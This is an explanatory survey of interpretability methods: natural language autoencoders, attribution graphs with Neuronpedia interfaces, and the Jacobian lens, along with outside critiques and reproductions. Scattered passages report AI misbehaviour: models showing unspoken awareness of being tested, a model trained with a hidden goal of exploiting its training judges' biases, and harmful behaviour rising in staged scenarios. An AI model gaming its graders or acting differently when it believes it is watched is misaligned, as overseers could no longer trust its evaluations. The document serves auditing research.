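A feature page leaves the reader to work out what a list of passages has in common. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces prose instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models, both copied from the model under study. The verbaliser, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z* of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, *R*, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation:

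```
z    = V(h)
loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²
FVE  = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − mean‖²
```

FVE, the fraction of variance explained, is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. An NLA reconstructs the activation from English text instead of the short list of active features an SAE uses.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes each one. The verbaliser learns to write that description from the model's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This brings the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.
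2. The verbaliser writes explanations for new activations and gets a higher reward the better the reconstructor rebuilds them. The reconstructor practises on the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

In Stage 1, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at a given point in the text, rather than to write a plain summary. When an explanation reads like a report of thoughts, that prompt is part of the reason. The researchers acknowledge that the procedure introduces unknown biases.

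The researchers tested some explanations by steering. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the explanation mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and edited the other rabbit words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. At sufficient strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly ended on "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

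The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. They caution that the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt and didn't reproduce through Anthropic's public API.

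Anthropic mainly uses NLAs to examine its own models before release. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the explanations indicated awareness of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote that it was being tested. They indicated the same awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Anthropic also had an AI agent investigate a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. With NLAs, the agent found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data. Without NLAs, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

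There is no independent record of what Claude "believes", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the first result indirectly. They made test prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was in a test, and the NLA measure moved as expected. They consider the measure useful for comparing conditions, but not for estimating the probability the model assigns to being tested.

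Outsiders can't run these tools on Claude. Neuronpedia hosts a public interface that reads activations from two open-weight models, at layer 53 of Llama 70B and layer 41 of Gemma 27B. Visitors can load a prepared scenario, such as a rhyme or a secret word, or start their own chat, then select any token to read an explanation of its activation. The page carries a notice that explanations may be incorrect. Anthropic has also released the training code and the NLAs for several open models, so a reader with enough computing power can repeat the editing experiments.

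### Why fluent text is harder to check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stays roughly flat through training. In the rabbit example, an explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another explanation named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the theme were more often right than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

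A reader can check a quotation against the prompt, but can't use the prompt to confirm or rule out a claim such as "the model is planning to mislead the grader". Such claims are the main reason for having an NLA, and they are the hardest to test.

An SAE label is easier to disprove because it applies to all text. The label "the colour red" implies that the feature will fire on "crimson" but not on "blue", so a single sentence can prove it wrong. An NLA explanation describes one activation and makes no prediction about other inputs. The verbaliser also produces text for every activation, whereas an SAE feature can stay inactive. The verbaliser's output is partly random, so a second run on the same activation can give a different explanation. An explanation of a few paragraphs also usually contains something that fits.

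Readers can partly compensate for the difference by changing the prompt. If, according to an explanation, the model inferred the user's country from a clue, removing the clue should also remove the country from the explanation. If the country remains, something else in the prompt may suggest it, or the verbaliser's output may be a guess.

The reconstruction score doesn't solve the problem. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while giving a wrong description of what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a related argument for judging an explanation claim by claim.

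*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) independently tested a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. It used the NLA's reconstructor to turn candidate explanations into activations, then picked the candidate whose activation was closest to the true one. This method chose the correct explanation over explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote explanations to change a single claim, for example "trademark" to "copyright". The method chose the original over these near copies only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

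This judge had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare each candidate with the true activation. Denamganaï assumes that the original explanation is true. If the NLA had invented the claim that the rewrite changed, neither version was right and the judge's choice was random. If that happened in 40% of cases, the judge would have been right about 67% of the time in the rest. The test comes from a single-author draft, used one small model, and covered only claims about the conversation, not about the model's reasoning.

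Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a broader set of tests on Qwen3-8B. Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani took part in its fellowship programme, so the tests weren't independent. They asked Qwen to guess an author's age group or native language, or the period of a book, once from the text and once from NLA explanations of its own activations on that text. Qwen guessed better with the explanations under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This is good evidence that NLAs can bring out information that is in the model but missing from its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, guessed much better than Qwen did either way, so a reader with a stronger model would have little use for the NLA on these questions.

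The explanations' scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a maths answer rose during the first 100 training steps and then fell, although the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training gradually replaces useful information in the explanations with details that help reconstruct the activation.

They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones throughout training. False claims became rarer, apparently because the explanations became vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language programme with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA's explanation named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward produced "academic event or presentation announcement", which is less likely to be false but also less informative. Fifty steps of the same reward at the end of training made claims more accurate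 with only a small increase in vagueness.

Neither change helped show whether something in the prompt caused an answer, which auditors often want to know. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and checked whether the explanations revealed when the hint had changed its answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 steps. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The blogger jaisood likewise concludes in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* that an explanation can mention an influence without indicating whether it changed the outcome. Readers can test this by editing the prompt and running the model again in any live interface with a chat box.

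## Public interfaces for attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to draw the route a model takes from one prompt to one output token. Steering tests what a feature does to the output, but it doesn't show this route. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes end in "Austin", so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model took.

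*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes a method for building attribution graphs. The method replaces the hard-to-interpret parts of the model with features, calculates how strongly each feature affected the others, and keeps only the most important connections.

### Transcoders in place of neurons

A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, whose neurons process each token separately. An SAE makes the activation at one point readable, but it doesn't explain how an MLP layer turns its input features into its output features. The MLP neurons are nonlinear, so the effect of one input feature depends on which others are active.

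A transcoder gets around this. It reads what the MLP layer reads and learns to predict what the layer writes, using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then leave out the neurons and follow the features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer but can write to that layer's output and to the output of every later MLP layer:

```
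a(l) = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) x(l) )
ŷ(l) = sum over k ≤ l of  W_dec(k→l) a(k)
```

Here *x(l)* is the residual stream at layer *l*, *a(l)* is the list of feature activations at that layer, and *ŷ(l)* is the predicted output of the MLP layer. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, as in Gemma Scope 2. Training balances prediction error against sparsity, as it does for an SAE. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

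A per-layer transcoder is simpler than a cross-layer one because its features write only to their own layer. Its graphs are longer, though, because many models amplify the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaces them with features in layer 1, and the average path from prompt to answer falls from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

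The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features and Denmark features strengthen one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph can't show this, so it misrepresents the original model if the same thing happens there.

### The replacement model and its errors

Replacing every MLP layer's output with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on at most 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest cases. Small errors add up because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

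A model that agrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model, with three additions:

- They calculate the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the true MLP output at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant. Each of these constants is an error node.
- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at the values they had when the original model read the prompt.
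- They do the same for the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors between layers.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error nodes make up any difference between them, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

Error nodes matter more for larger models. The largest transcoders had a normalised prediction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235.

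### Nodes, edges and pruning

A graph has four kinds of node: features active on a particular token, the tokens of the prompt, error nodes, and the candidates for the next token. The edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* has the weight

```
A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)
```

where *a_s* is the activation of *s*, and *w(s→t)* is its linear effect on *t* per unit of activation. To get *w*, the software compares the directions that *s* writes with the direction that *t* reads, and adds up the effect over every path between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. This simple multiplication works only because the researchers have fixed or replaced everything nonlinear between *s* and *t*.

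A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold is applied. In a made-up example, a feature has a threshold of 1 and three inputs. A source with activation 5 and *w* = 0.4 contributes 2, another with activation 2 and *w* = −0.5 contributes −1, and an error node contributes 0.5. The sum is 1.5, so the feature fires. Without the first source, the sum would be −0.5 and the feature would not fire.

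The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the software ranks the nodes by their influence on the answer. It ignores the signs of the edges and scales each node's inputs to add up to 1. In the example, the three inputs have shares of 57%, 29% and 14%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the answer. If the feature supplies 40% of the answer's input, the feature's first input has an influence of 0.57 × 0.40, or 23%, through this path.

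By default, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence, then the edges that carry about 98% of what is left. This reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. They published four versions of one graph, for a prompt asking the model to complete the acronym of an invented security group:

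| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and prompt tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight for influential nodes. Discarded nodes count as errors.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence that the graph traces from the answer back to the prompt without passing through an error node. If 80% of the inputs are explained at each step, a two-step path is only 64% explained. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37.

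### What a reader sees and edits

Neuronpedia's interface arranges nodes by token from left to right and by layer from bottom to top. Clicking a node shows its strongest connections and the feature's page. For prompts longer than 16 tokens, a button spreads out the graph so the reader can scroll along it.

The software behind it is the circuit-tracer library, which Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. Visitors can choose the generation and pruning settings. By default, the library traces back from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability but no more than ten, and includes at most 7,500 features, according to the package's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*.

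Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so the reader makes a smaller one:

1. Ctrl-clicking a node pins it to a separate panel, the subgraph.
2. Holding G while clicking several nodes merges them into a supernode, a group that the reader treats as one step.
3. The reader can write a label for a node or supernode, then save the subgraph or share it through its web address.

Supernodes are necessary because features are often narrower than the step they belong to. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, although only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

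Grouping features into supernodes is a matter of judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate it, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They leave readers to decide whether the groups in their paper make sense, which is one of the checks the interface is best suited to. A reader can open every feature in a supernode called "Texas" and see whether each feature's examples are about Texas.

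The feature labels also need checking. Many features in the later layers are best described by the word they make the model write next, and the older labelling method tends to miss this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using that method, labelled one Gemma feature "citation numbers". Lin wrote a new method that also shows the labelling model the tokens that follow the strongest activations. For this feature those tokens were all "8", and the label became "say 8". He expects the new method to be worse at noticing patterns that span longer passages. People mislabel features too. Ameisen and colleagues, working from example texts, thought one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, when it responded to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

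### The Dallas example

For the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B, the graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, combines Texas with "capital", and arrives at Austin. A reader can group the features into supernodes for these steps and then intervene on them. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tried three interventions when Neuronpedia introduced steering for graphs that August:

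| Intervention | Next word |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" supernode | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" supernode | Albany |
| Add a feature for California | Sacramento |

Suppressing "capital" leaves the state but removes the instruction to name its capital. Suppressing "Texas" removes the state but leaves that instruction, which fits the answer Albany, the capital of a different state. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not, alone, explain why the two suppressions change the answer in different ways. The California result is stronger evidence, because the hypothesis predicts one particular word that has no connection with Dallas. Lin concluded that the results don't prove the hypothesis but are "pretty strong evidence" that it is on the right track.

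Lin's interventions don't show that the graph is complete, partly because other routes can exist alongside the one tested. In both Gemma and Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. The interventions also don't measure how much each route contributes, and suppressing a feature can exaggerate its importance. Suppose "Austin" leads "Albany" by 3 points in the model's scores, with 2 from the path through Texas and 1 from the shortcut. Setting the Texas features to zero would leave Austin ahead by 1. Setting them to minus their original value would put Albany ahead by 1, although the shortcut is still there. Ameisen and colleagues report that they often had to use negative values like these to change the output.

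The California result might instead occur because the feature makes the word "Sacramento" more likely, whatever the question. This is worth ruling out because Lin advises choosing features from the later layers, which are closest to the output. A reader can check the feature's page for the tokens it promotes, or add the feature while the model completes "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the feature represents California, the answer should become Los Angeles.

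The prediction about Texas was also imprecise. The graph implies that the answer should stop being Austin, but nothing in it indicates that the new answer should be Albany. The three tests don't involve the error nodes, the fixed attention patterns, or the features that pruning removed.

### The published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment in more detail on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those that make the model name a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer to Sacramento. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed stronger interventions, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less naturally.

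Two models from different companies thus behave similarly on this question, but outsiders have been able to intervene on only one of them. The Haiku graphs use the same kind of interface, with clickable nodes, feature pages and groups, and Anthropic has published the interface's code under an open licence. A reader can look for strong paths that the paper's simplified diagram omits, or check how many of a node's inputs are errors, but can't change the prompt, generate a new graph or repeat an intervention.

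One case study examines a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing the automated judges used in its training by exploiting their known biases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue formatting. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of one biased behaviour, in which the model adds an unrequested verse about the poem it has just written, from about 48% to 12%. Outside readers can browse the graph for that verse but have to accept the two percentages as reported.

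The published graphs are also selected from the successes, so someone who browses only these will overestimate how often the method works. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even in the successful case studies, they say, the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The methods paper partly corrects for this selection for the 18-layer model by including a random sample of prompts with two graphs for each, one per type of transcoder.

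Readers can generate attribution graphs for open-weight models from their own prompts. When Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library in May 2025, it described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps, and readers can test how much they reveal by trying different prompts. By August, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. On their own computers, readers can now use the library with Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 models of up to 14 billion and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma 2 2B fits on the free GPUs in Google Colab. It is also the only model that the library's documentation lists for interventions on Neuronpedia.

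Researchers who use other methods or models can upload their graphs to the site if the files follow its format. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has uploaded one for GPT-2 Small, and EleutherAI has uploaded one for a small four-layer model.

### Prompts on which a graph explains little

Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word follows the first "Aunt".

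Attribution graphs leave out how attention patterns are computed, which can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with three options, and it correctly chose (B) 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature on the tokens after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In separate experiments, they found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but they could only guess at the rest.

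In other cases, errors make a response hard to trace. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They don't find these errors surprising, since such text is unlike most of what the transcoder was trained on.

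A graph also includes only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress the features for being unable to answer a question, so a graph for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan shows no "can't answer" node. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing that question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A reader can make the same kind of comparison on Neuronpedia by generating graphs for two prompts that differ in a single word.

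Neuronpedia also limits prompt length. When it added Qwen3 4B in August 2025, it accepted at most 64 tokens for that model, roughly 50 English words, and didn't yet allow steering. Lin planned to raise the limit after improving memory use. The limit is a particular problem for Qwen3 4B because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Lin had hoped people would compare this reasoning with the steps in the graph. Researchers didn't yet know whether graphs would remain readable for prompts of thousands of tokens.

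### Other transcoders, attention and motifs

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025) compares ways of building attribution graphs, with results on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, and four teams divided the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder. For GPT-2, they gave the main types roughly equal numbers of parameters and 100 million tokens of training, and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts.

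Cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones, but not dramatically. Two attempts to improve on the basic designs showed that imitating the original model more closely doesn't always produce a better graph. In the first, adding a linear connection to per-layer transcoders made their predictions more accurate. This helped somewhat on Llama but didn't raise the replacement score on GPT-2, possibly because the connection passes on errors from earlier layers. In the second, the researchers trained a set of transcoders further so that the whole replacement model behaved more like GPT-2. The gap between the two models' outputs shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on the measure they used, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

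The same prompt on the same model can give different graphs depending on the transcoders, so a reader comparing two graphs needs to know which transcoders were used for each. For Gemma 2 2B, circuit-tracer has three sets, one per-layer and two cross-layer. Most readers will use released sets because training a new one takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,800 hours.

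OpenMOSS's extension covers the missing attention by replacing both the attention and MLP layers with sparse features. Lin and colleagues added these graphs to Neuronpedia in April 2026 for Qwen3-1.7B, with the Dallas question as the example. Triangles stand for attention features and circles for transcoder features. Clicking a triangle lists the features that made the model attend from one token to another, individually and in pairs, with one feature from each token.

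This is the kind of information that was missing for the question about the Second World War. Ameisen and colleagues had foreseen such an analysis and its main difficulty, the number of feature pairs. With about 100 active features on each token, any two tokens have about 10,000 possible pairs. An OpenMOSS graph therefore adds another layer of selection, and it covers a much smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

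Circuit-Motifs, by Michael J. Kenney, analyses the shape of a graph instead of its labels. It loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and searches for motifs, small wiring patterns that biologists use to analyse gene networks. In the Dallas graph, it finds a "coherent feedforward loop" that Lindsey and colleagues had already pointed out, in which Dallas supports Austin both directly and through Texas. This avoids unreliable labels, but a graph's shape depends on the pruning threshold and the type of transcoder. A motif that appears with per-layer transcoders may vanish with cross-layer ones, as the Copenhagen chain did, so it is worth checking with both.

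### Whether the graph matches the model's own mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a different method from the one the layer uses. Ameisen and colleagues call a transcoder mechanistically faithful if it uses the same method as the layer, and they measured this in two ways on the 18-layer model.

One test removed each feature in 20 graphs in turn and recorded how much the downstream features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between this change and the influence shown in the graph was 0.72, so connections the graph ranks as strong usually are strong. A second test made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew with each layer after that, more in size than in direction. A claim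 about two features a few layers apart is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain across the whole network.

Some interventions are weak evidence for an attribution graph because they can hardly fail. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making a word more likely. With attention fixed, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, because the edge between them is a calculation of that effect. Only the changes in C and in the word's probability test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

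This answers part of the objection. The Dallas interventions pass the test because they changed the model's answer. But the researchers usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, and they chose the strengths by trial and error. Both choices make a confirming result easier to get. Neuronpedia users who try several strengths until the answer changes have the same problem. The controls for steering a single feature, such as a random direction of the same strength, apply here too.

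When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its attribution graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. These paths include "lookup table" features, such as one that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

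Kantamneni and Tegmark had presented evidence that language models represent numbers on a kind of helix and add them by something like rotation, but the graphs show no helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its shape. *Circuit Tracing* interprets the lookup features more favourably, as coarse and fine versions of the same rotation method. It also notes that some important features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a purely periodic account. Both descriptions could be correct at different levels, but a graph can't show that the helix is there.

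To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models combine several rough rules or whether the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and found some features that respond only to a narrow range of years. This narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders learn. An earlier analysis of the same task had found a somewhat different mechanism.

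Looking at many prompts can help separate the model's rules from such side effects, because a single graph shows only how the model added two particular numbers. The part of a connection that doesn't depend on the prompt can be calculated from the transcoder's weights, but most of these global connections are hard to interpret. Features that never fire together can have strong connections that play no role in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got clearer results by restricting the calculation to features active on two-digit addition. Their paper includes an interactive map of 2,931 such features in the 18-layer model, where readers can trace connections from the lookup features to the sums they support without choosing a prompt first.

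## What outside readers confirmed, disputed and added

Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens and released its code in July 2026, and Neuronpedia opened a live interface for it the same week. By November, researchers and hobbyists had rebuilt the lens, run it on models with 124 million to 397 billion parameters, disputed what it measures and published improved versions. Few claims published with an interactive tool have such a full public record of checks.

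### How the lens works and what Anthropic claims for it

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies a model's last step to an activation from a middle layer. That step normalises the vector and scores every token against it. The technique assumes that the middle layers store a concept along the same direction as the last layer, which may not be true. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by first converting the activation into the form that the last layer uses.

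The conversion relies on a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each slope measures how much one number in a late vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly.

```
J_l     = average of ∂h(late, t') / ∂h(l, t)
          over prompts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t
lens(h) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l · h ) )
```

Here *h(l, t)* is the residual stream at layer *l* and token *t*, and W_U holds the stored token vectors. Fitting and using a lens takes four steps:

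1. Run a prompt through the model.
2. Work backwards from the late layer to get the slopes, with one backward pass for each dimension of the vector.
3. Average the slopes over positions and prompts. Anthropic used 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by the average, apply the model's own normalisation and W_U, and sort the tokens by score.

Replacing J_l with the identity matrix turns the formula into the logit lens. A made-up two-dimensional model stores the vectors (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight", and its activation at a middle layer is (0.2, 1). The logit lens ranks "eight" first. If the later layers swap the two numbers on average, J_l turns the activation into (1, 0.2), and the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

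Step 3 averages over many prompts because the slopes from a single prompt reflect both the model's general tendency to say a word and how it uses the concept in that prompt. The averaging is meant to leave only the general tendency.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues claim that the words the lens finds are concepts the model is reasoning with. They define the J-space as the space of activations made from a few of the lens's word directions, and compare it with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to the whole brain. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

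The most important evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes from interventions. A swap measures how much of two words' directions an activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves the rest unchanged. In their external commentary on the paper, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) single out an experiment in which Claude reads a passage in Spanish and the researchers swap "Spanish" for "French". When asked which language the passage is in, Claude answers French, and it gives "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it still continues the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the J-space likewise leaves Claude's writing fluent but makes it worse at tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

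Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and that its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the readouts are most informative between 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Questions that changed the paper before publication

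Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper before it came out. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory that the J-space is supposed to resemble, exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026.

Outside readers objected that the draft hadn't shown "ignition", in which a stimulus seems either to enter the brain's workspace completely or to fade, with little in between. They also thought that the J-space's capacity of about 25 concepts at a time was high compared with the three or four items that people hold in working memory. Anthropic ran more analyses in response. These found that when evidence was ambiguous, Claude's early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. They also found that the 25 or so concepts belonged to about six coherent ideas.

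Dehaene and colleagues still say ignition has not been fully demonstrated. They propose showing a multimodal model the same image at gradually increasing contrast and checking whether the J-space switches on suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. Only Anthropic can run this experiment on Claude, so the commentators must rely on the team whose claim they are questioning for the result.

### A reproduction on Qwen

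Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was also on Anthropic's list of commentators. He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, used an advance draft to build their own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that they reproduced the paper's core claims. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, because Anthropic's tests had shown that 10 prompts do almost as well as 1,000.

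This is good evidence that the method works outside Claude and doesn't depend on Anthropic's software. But the team knew what it was supposed to find, and it checked its lens with the paper's own tests.

Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the swaps. According to Gurnee and colleagues, when the model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it computes "France" and then uses that to find "Paris". Alternatively, the model might add a general direction for Frenchness to a direction for capital cities, with no intermediate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" in the middle layers should change the answer about equally. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better, which counts against the simpler explanation. On some Qwen prompts, however, Nanda found the two swaps about equally effective, so the simpler explanation remains possible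 there.

He found the arithmetic experiments more convincing. In a multi-step calculation, the intermediate results became readable in successive bands of layers, in the order a person would calculate them. Anthropic found the same bands without the lens, using directions it obtained by averaging differences between activations. Agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the lens created the pattern.

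Nanda was less sure about experiments that remove a concept and then let the model write freely. In one of Anthropic's tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude was in a staged scenario, and removing the directions for these words made harmful behaviour more common. The removal may have had this effect only because it stopped the model from writing such words, since a model that has just written "this looks fake" will probably behave differently afterwards. Researchers could test this by blocking the words from the output without changing the activations, then comparing the effects.

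Nanda considers the lens useful for coming up with hypotheses about a model and less useful for confirming them. If the lens indicated that a model knew it was being tested, he would raise his estimate of how likely that was "by a moderate amount".

### New tokens that Claude's vocabulary could not show

The Qwen reproduction also found a pattern that wasn't in Anthropic's paper. Four Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", kept appearing in the readouts when a sentence was ambiguous. For example, they appear at an unexpected line break after "the drummer boy marched in line", and "song" or "poem" appears soon after. The Chinese tokens were less common when the researchers added text that made the genre clear.

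Nanda and his colleagues call these interpretative meta-tokens, because they seem to describe what the model is doing rather than what is in the text. Steering against them made Qwen worse at working out the context. The researchers call the result preliminary. They picked the sample completions by hand, and steering can simply damage a model.

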